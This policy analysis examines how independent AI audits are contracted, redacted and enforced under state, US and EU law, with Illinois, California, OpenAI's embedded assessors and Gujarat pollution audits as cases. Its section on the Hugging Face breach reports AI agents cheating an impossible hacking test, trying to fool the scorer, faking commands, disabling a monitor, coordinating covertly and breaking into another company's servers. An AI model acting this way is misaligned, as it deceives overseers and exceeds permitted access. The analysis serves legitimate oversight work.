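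The auditor may depend on the developer for money. If one client provides half of a firm's income, a report that loses the client could lead to layoffs. A nonprofit with other funding can refuse payment. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' fees, though it does need their cooperation. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to models and free use of them for its research.

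The contract also sets the audit's scope, which might be limited to one product in May even though the agents disabled the monitor on a different product in June. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for outside assessments. These assessments offer less protection if the developer writes all the questions, because it won't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. A developer that also picks the interviewees and allows only two weeks may never have to refuse a request, because the auditor will run out of time before making the difficult ones.

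The developer may have a right to comment on, redact or approve the auditor's draft. Suppose the auditor concludes in the draft that agents disabled the monitor in 40 of 10,000 sessions by using a flaw in the logging software. With a right to comment, the developer can point out that 25 of the 40 were deliberate tests, and the auditor decides whether to correct the figure. With a right to redact, the developer can remove the description of the flaw, which is sensible until engineers fix the flaw, but the developer may also try to remove the figure. With a right to approve, the developer can stop publication.

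How much a developer can redact depends on what counts as confidential. Almost everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public, so a confidentiality clause that applies to all non-public information also applies to the findings. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An auditor's right to publish therefore means little unless the contract limits the grounds for redaction and sets a deadline for the developer to request it.

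A contract can bar the developer from suing the auditor or closing the auditor's accounts over a critical report, but preventing the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year is much harder. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

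On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI and published their report on 26 August.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the attack to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and capture a "flag", a secret code that proves success. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages.

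The agents quickly worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they tried to fool it. One agent coordinated much of this work, assigning tasks to hundreds of others. Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the group.

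The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions.

| Agreed question | What the investigators found | What they could not establish |
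|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model ran about 95 percent of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5 percent | Whether other models ran a few of them |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To use only the specified vulnerability | Whether training to work with other agents made them obey requests on the message board |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Set up the message board on 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and ran their own code on its servers on 11 July | Exact times for individual actions |
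| How did they reason? | They knew the attack was out of bounds but wanted to help the group cheat | Whether AI summaries made the reasoning look better than it was |
| Did they conceal their actions? | At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands, all obvious small tests | Whether subtler fakes escaped notice |
| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files | The full content of messages sent through other channels |
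| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat | How the tendency to cheat arose in training |

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed a day before the agreement, in a post on how outsiders should investigate incidents like this. But the agreement left out three other topics from that post: whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another breach.

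These limits affected what the investigators could conclude. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed requests from strangers on the message board. That could matter a great deal for preventing another attack, but investigating it was out of scope. The agreed period also began after agents had started using unsanctioned message boards in training, in May, and ended while they were still compromising OpenAI's own systems.

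On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board and about $400,000 of free computing credits, and let the investigators question nine of its researchers.

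The investigators then checked whether OpenAI had given them enough files. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them, and estimated that the agents in their files were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor who has to rely on files the developer selects can use a similar check. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, they would have had only the first, much smaller set of files.

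They couldn't send questions to the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They could read what the agents had done, but couldn't rerun the model on solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated. They used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice the model lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have.

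OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues state in their report that they note every redaction important to their conclusions. One note says OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, to protect its intellectual property.

The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. A developer can have this influence without paying the auditor or requesting any changes.

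OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's own account, which drew on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues didn't see that account before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so they don't vouch for it.

### The terms for OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a separate task for each of the four assessors, who work inside the company. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for examining the models' internals.

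| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
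| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior at a developer, covering internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote that its researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than the proposal.

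METR's agreement with OpenAI covers a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, so it has more freedom than it would with a fixed list of questions. But if METR finds nothing wrong, it won't know whether agents misbehave after other training runs, or when OpenAI's staff use them with different tools. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

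Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of an assessor's terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

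The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide the most important finding. If OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception by a more capable internal one, the committee would learn of the failure, but the public would see only the results for released models. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

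Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can suggest names for OpenAI's list of approved interviewees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

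Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says a model switched off a monitor in October, Apollo would need the log or OpenAI's confirmation. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip, but it is a serious obstacle if the log no longer exists.

Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing publicly by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole assignment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and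 that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

If Meinke's description is right, Apollo can't properly assess the claim that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, because training records wouldn't show what the finished model did once employees were using it. Part of the dispute may be about timing, since OpenAI had announced a two-stage assessment and Chen was describing the initial access. An agreement that listed the models, dates and records for both stages would have left less to dispute.

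Goodfire's work seems closer to consulting than auditing, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. TheZvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with that company.

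TheZvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is the main question Illinois auditors will have to answer.

OpenAI's employees may also hesitate to help the assessors. The company recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, according to TheZvi. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, Boise State Public Radio reported. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, other engineers may decide that talking to Apollo isn't worth the risk. Contracts that protect only the auditor from retaliation wouldn't solve this problem.

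### Anthropic's evaluator and the right to publish

Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In private, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

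Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. Evaluators are therefore least independent when they are new, which is also when they have the most reason to please the company. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could hold back Faculty's first report. In September, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings.

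OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The November terms for Apollo and Transluce fit this description and are better than the June terms, under which OpenAI had to approve METR's entire post.

These negotiations followed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

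1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

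The accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish audit reports. A company could receive a damning report, give it to the board, fix the problem and keep every promise in the accord without the public hearing about it.

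OpenAI linked its November program to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord leaves open whether the four steps will later become law. If Congress adopted them unchanged, audits would be compulsory, but the developer would still choose the auditor and control what the public reads.

Evaluators have proposed three minimum conditions in an open letter: independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Evaluators would benefit from these terms, but the Hugging Face investigation gives independent reasons to want the first two. The investigators needed OpenAI's permission to publish non-public evidence, and they couldn't follow their best lead about why the agents had cooperated.

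### Changing who picks and pays

The Illinois Act bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, such as shares, and from accepting pay that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favorable conclusion. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how much it can matter who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there chose and paid their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator and 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team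 repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones.

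The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far easier than judging whether an AI company could detect a deceptive model. Two competent AI auditors could reasonably disagree about a safeguard, so their disagreement wouldn't show that either had made a mistake, as it would with smoke measurements. Repeat checks would therefore work best on the more factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether staff ran a required test before release.

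Credit ratings provide evidence about the effect of payment alone. Investors in the United States once paid for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, it raised its ratings and the difference disappeared. Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, but the timing suggests that who paid affected the ratings.

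AI audits have no obvious group of customers, like bond investors, who could pay instead of the developers. A legislature could charge every large developer a fee, perhaps based on revenue, and have a public body pay the auditors. Six developers paying $3 million each would raise $18 million a year, enough for a $2 million audit of each company and $6 million of repeat checks. If developers still chose their auditors, audit firms would compete to be chosen, so pooled fees work best when someone else assigns the auditors.

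Random assignment is difficult with so few qualified auditors. Suppose a state has eight licensed firms. Three work for rivals of the developer, and two have nobody who can test biological risks. That leaves three to draw from, and the developer may have legitimate security objections to one. The public body could clear firms in advance and let the developer reject a firm only for a stated reason. The same firms would often audit the same developers, but a developer still couldn't punish a critical report by withholding the next contract.

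The FRONTIER Act proposes licensing its independent verification organizations. Licensing can keep out unqualified firms, but it does less to address conflicts of interest among qualified ones. Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm when it approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. A license is a stronger safeguard if the regulator inspects the auditor's work and can revoke it.

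Congress took that approach to financial auditing in 2002, after Enron collapsed. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Public companies help fund the board through a compulsory fee, but each still hires and pays its own auditor.

Some evidence suggests that the inspections help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors whom the board could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways.

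A similar body for AI could reread a sample of transcripts, repeat some tests and ask why an auditor had accepted a refusal. It would need technical staff and access to auditors' working papers. The Illinois Act lets developers stop auditors from keeping those papers. But the body could start with the existing auditors, while random assignment would have to wait until there were enough firms to make it practical.

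Contracts could reduce the pressure on auditors in the meantime. A developer could appoint an auditor for four years, give up the right to dismiss it over its findings, and bar it from a second term. The auditor would then have no renewal to protect, although its staff might still hope for jobs at the developer. A cooling-off period before they could take those jobs would help, and would be a small burden if it applied only to the people who led the audit.

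## Enforcement: who can challenge a refusal, before whom, and with what result

An auditor with a secure contract still needs a way to respond when a developer refuses to hand over a file. So does a journalist who receives a heavily redacted document, or a reader who suspects that a release report leaves out the worst result.

Someone whose FOIA request fails can sue. If they win, they get the document and may recover legal fees, and the agency pays no fine. Under the state AI laws, an attorney general who wins collects a penalty for the state, but the penalty clauses don't require the developer to publish what it left out. A developer that still withheld the information would risk a second penalty, which it might prefer to publishing.

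| Route | Who can bring a case | Who decides | Who has to prove what | Does the decider see the withheld material? | Result of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA request | The requester | Federal judge | The agency must justify withholding | Yes, if the judge asks for it | The document |
| State disclosure duty or Illinois audit | The state's attorney general | State judge | The attorney general must prove a violation | Only if the attorney general obtains it | A penalty |
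| FRONTIER Act audit (proposed) | The US attorney general or a participating state's | Federal judge | The attorney general must prove a violation | Yes, if a party produces it in court | A daily penalty and an order to comply |
| EU AI Act inspection | The European Commission | The Commission, then the EU's courts | The Commission must prove a violation | Yes, the Commission can demand it | A fine and an order to comply |
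| EU platform data request | The researcher applies | National coordinator | The researcher must show a need; the platform must justify an objection | Not necessarily | The data |
| Voluntary audit | The auditor, if the contract allows it | Whoever the contract names, or a court | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Whatever the contract promises |

The burden of proof matters most to people who haven't seen the document. In a FOIA case the burden falls on the government, but an attorney general who suspects that a developer redacted too much has to prove it, mostly with evidence that the developer holds.

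Ziosi and her co-authors describe California's approach as letting companies manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. But SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general power to inspect developers, so the attorney general has to use general powers, such as a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence), to see original documents.

### What Illinois can penalize

Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's Act lists the failures that can cost a large developer money:

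- failing to publish or send a required document in compliant form
- making a false or misleading statement that the Act bans
- failing to have the annual audit done
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- breaking its own framework

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The Act creates no private right of action, so an auditor or a member of the public can't sue over a violation. It also doesn't explain how to count violations, so a developer that skipped five tests its framework required might have committed one violation or five.

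Section 25 sets no penalty for smaller developers, even if they fail to report an incident. California's penalty clause also covers only large developers (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

Refusing an auditor access isn't on the Illinois list. If a developer refuses all access, no audit takes place, and the attorney general can sue over the missing audit. A partial refusal is harder to challenge, such as when an auditor asks for the logs of 40 tests, the developer provides 34, and the auditor signs a report based on those.

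The attorney general could argue that the Act penalizes failing to have an audit "as required by subsection (d)", that subsection (d) entitles the auditor to everything reasonably necessary, and that an audit without necessary logs therefore doesn't meet the requirement. The developer could reply that it hired an auditor, that a signed report exists, and that the legislature didn't intend to penalize a refusal of access because it listed five failures and left that one out.

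The attorney general has the better argument, because the developer's reading would leave the access right with almost no force. But the attorney general would also have to show that the six missing logs were necessary, and the auditor's signature suggests they weren't.

An auditor that is refused access has the most influence before it signs the report. It can log each refusal and report it as a finding, because the report must describe material deviations from section 10, which includes the auditor's right of access. The developer would have to publish that finding, since it can't redact material just because it is embarrassing. If the missing evidence is important enough, the auditor can decline to sign.

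Going straight to the attorney general is riskier for the auditor, because the developer may have bound it to confidentiality. The auditor can avoid this by insisting on a contract that lets it report refusals to the state. If the contract also lists the records the developer must provide, the auditor could sue for breach without relying on the Act.

The Illinois attorney general might still struggle to see the evidence behind the report. The Act provides only a redacted copy, but Section 30 preserves remedies under other laws, and the attorney general could subpoena more in a consumer fraud investigation. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have entitled that state's attorney general to the auditor's unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex, but the governor vetoed it.

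### How the penalties compare

| Law | Maximum penalty | Does it penalize refusing an auditor or inspector? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No, because it creates no audit right |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No, because it creates no audit right |
| Illinois Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Not expressly |
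| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

Legislators reduced the state penalties during drafting. California's maximum was originally $10 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and New York's first version allowed up to $30 million for repeat offenses. California also narrowed the grounds for a penalty. According to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over any violation, while SB 53 allows penalties only for listed failures.

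Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer that withheld the six logs for 30 days could owe $30 million, and a court could order it to hand them over. An IVO could refer a refusal of access, or any other violation of the bill's section on IVOs, to the U.S. attorney general. The largest penalty is for breaking an emergency order that restricts a dangerous model. The fine would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, and a willful violation would be a crime.

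The bill also lets the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general challenge a redaction in an IVO's report as too broad. The Under Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to review the redaction and may read the original. A member of the public would have to persuade one of these attorneys general to request a review. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to restore a wrongly redacted passage, but a developer that refused could face daily penalties for publishing a noncompliant report.

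The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.5 billion. It could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Whether the fines are large enough to matter

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, November 2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation in about 23 minutes. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million for each day of a violation would be about half a percent of its daily revenue. A developer that expected an auditor to find something seriously damaging might choose to pay any of these penalties rather than allow the audit.

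A company that obstructed its auditor could lose more from missed sales than from penalties, because a bank or government department might not buy its AI services. Even small penalties may affect how companies plan, because their lawyers usually advise them to obey the law. The law firm Hunton (2026) suggests that developers might build their compliance programs around the strictest of the three states' rules.

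Lawsuits over injuries could also make audits more valuable to developers. Governor Newsom signed California's two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, if a company is sued over harm from an AI model, having had an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). A jury might be more sympathetic to a developer that had invited scrutiny, but if the audit report listed several refused requests, the injured person's lawyer could suggest that the company was hiding something.

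These pressures work only if people learn about the refusal. AB 1405 helps by requiring reports on the audits it covers to describe the audits' limitations. But California doesn't require developers to have these audits, and the new laws' sanctions apply to auditors. The state can remove an auditor from its register for breaking the rules, but CalMatters' summary of the bill describes no way for an auditor to report a developer that obstructs an audit.

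### Complaints about broken safety frameworks

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 several times. In February 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that Midas had misinterpreted the framework but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The company said it had clarified in the model's release report when the safeguards applied.

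This dispute shows how vague wording can protect a developer. A court would have to decide what the framework meant before deciding whether OpenAI had broken it. If the company can settle that meaning in the report announcing the model, it has little reason to write the framework clearly.

Midas's September complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a second framework, under which it would rate each new model from one to three on cyberattacks, weapons risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Midas found no such ratings in the release reports for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026).

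OpenAI said it complied with the law and had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. Midas objected that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk the Hugging Face breach had just highlighted.

OpenAI might have assigned the ratings without publishing them. An auditor could find out by asking to see them. Midas can't demand them or sue over their absence, so it has to hope that the attorney general will investigate.

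### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November 2026, but relied on older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it tested its models.

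He is asking the court to order changes at the company, take any profits it made from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of those counted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000.

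But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court did so when it approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a court did the same with OpenAI's statements about safety, the older law could cost the company far more than SB 53 would.

The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be for a state to get evidence. Weeks earlier, Bonta's office had served a subpoena on OpenAI and invited the public to send in information (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling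 and says it has briefed the office several times.

If the complaint is accurate, the state's legal demand had produced much less than the roughly 1,300 full transcripts that OpenAI voluntarily gave the outside investigators. The complaint, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), argues that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

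A lawsuit gives the state a stronger tool, discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. A judge can order OpenAI to produce a document and punish it for refusing. The judge can limit who reads the document to protect trade secrets, but exhibits the court relies on are normally public unless the judge finds good reason to seal them. If the parties settle first, the public may see very little.

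### Other investigations and private lawsuits

Other officials are also using general laws. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation into deceptive trade practices. State attorneys general warned the company in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that they intended to take "decisive action" to protect their citizens. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, though Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

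Private groups can sometimes also use general laws. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a fifth developer after the November election. They asked a California court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party sue only if it has lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

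The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address potential harms from AI models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits may therefore have standing to sue, but an order halting the development of AI models would be extraordinary. A narrower suit over a misleading safety statement would be more likely to succeed, and discovery could still reveal internal documents.

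### Europe's decision against X

The European Commission's case against the social network X gives some idea of how the Commission might use its power to fine model developers. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, and its application process created unnecessary barriers. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its misleading blue checkmarks.

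The Commission had opened the case two years earlier. The fine would have given nothing to a researcher who wanted to study an election in 2024, and the data would have come too late to be useful. But the Commission also required X to submit a plan for fixing the problem, which could help later researchers. An American state that wins only a penalty can't count on helping later researchers in this way.

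The case concerned public posts, which are much less sensitive than a developer's test results, so an AI company would have stronger grounds for refusing. But the Commission would be requesting access for itself, under a law that allows a fine for refusal, and wouldn't have to wait for outside researchers to complain.

### What bans on false statements add

The state bans on false statements also cover a developer's voluntary statements, so they can apply even where refusing access carries no penalty. Suppose a company refuses its auditor six logs, then announces that the auditor had "complete access". Illinois might not be able to penalize the refusal, but it could argue that the announcement was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

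The FRONTIER Act's ban would be narrower. It would cover only statements in a model's transparency report, and only if the developer knowingly makes an inaccurate statement or creates a false impression. It would not cover a false blog post, but the bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so an attorney general could still challenge the post under consumer protection law.

Like compliance audits, these bans give developers a reason to make vague claims, so the law must also set minimum requirements for what a report contains. To prove even a detailed claim false, the attorney general needs evidence from inside the company, which often has to come from an employee.

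### What whistleblower protection adds

Illinois protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a violation or danger, and is still protected if that belief turns out to be wrong.

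Outside auditors and journalists aren't on the list of people an employee can tell. An engineer who tells the auditor that a test log is missing may therefore have no protection under this section, although the auditor is the person best placed to check. The legislature could easily add auditors, who already have a duty to protect the developer's secrets.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee gets an update every month, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least every three months, except any officer or director accused in a report. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that they didn't know about a problem.

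In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), the only other remedy is an injunction, so an engineer who lost valuable shares would have to seek compensation under another law.

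In Illinois, section 25 doesn't penalize retaliation, so an employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the AI law leaves in place.

Investigators can also put whistleblowers at risk. Alabama's subpoena asks for the names of OpenAI employees who raised safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The names would help the state find witnesses. But some employees may have spoken up on the understanding that the company would keep their names internal, and others may now hesitate to put concerns in writing. The state could reduce this risk by first asking for the concerns without names, then inviting the employees to come forward.

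### Following one test report through every route

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model in March 2028 with its safeguards off. The model takes over a power company's simulated network in 6 of 20 attempts. The framework requires extra safeguards at 8 of 20, so the developer adds none. The developer starts using the model internally in April and releases it in June.

The 60-page test report contains the score, the attack code and a description of a new training method. It also contains an engineer's note that the team ran out of computing budget and stopped five attempts early, so the true score could be as high as 11.

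| Reader | What the reader sees | How the reader can contest the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | A statement in the release report that the model was below the limit | Complain to the attorney general, who doesn't have to act |
| Illinois emergency agency | A confidential summary of the assessment | Ask the developer for more, or ask the attorney general to investigate |
| Reporter using the state's freedom of information law | Nothing | Sue, but probably lose, because the summary is exempt |
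| Reporter using FOIA, if the developer gave CAISI the report | Perhaps a redacted copy | Sue, and ask the judge to read the original |
| Illinois auditor | The whole report, if the audit reasonably requires it | Report a refusal as a deviation, or decline to sign |
| IVO, if the FRONTIER Act passes | The whole report, with a right to interview the engineer | Refer a refusal to the US attorney general |
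| European Commission | The whole report, if it asks | Fine the developer for refusing |
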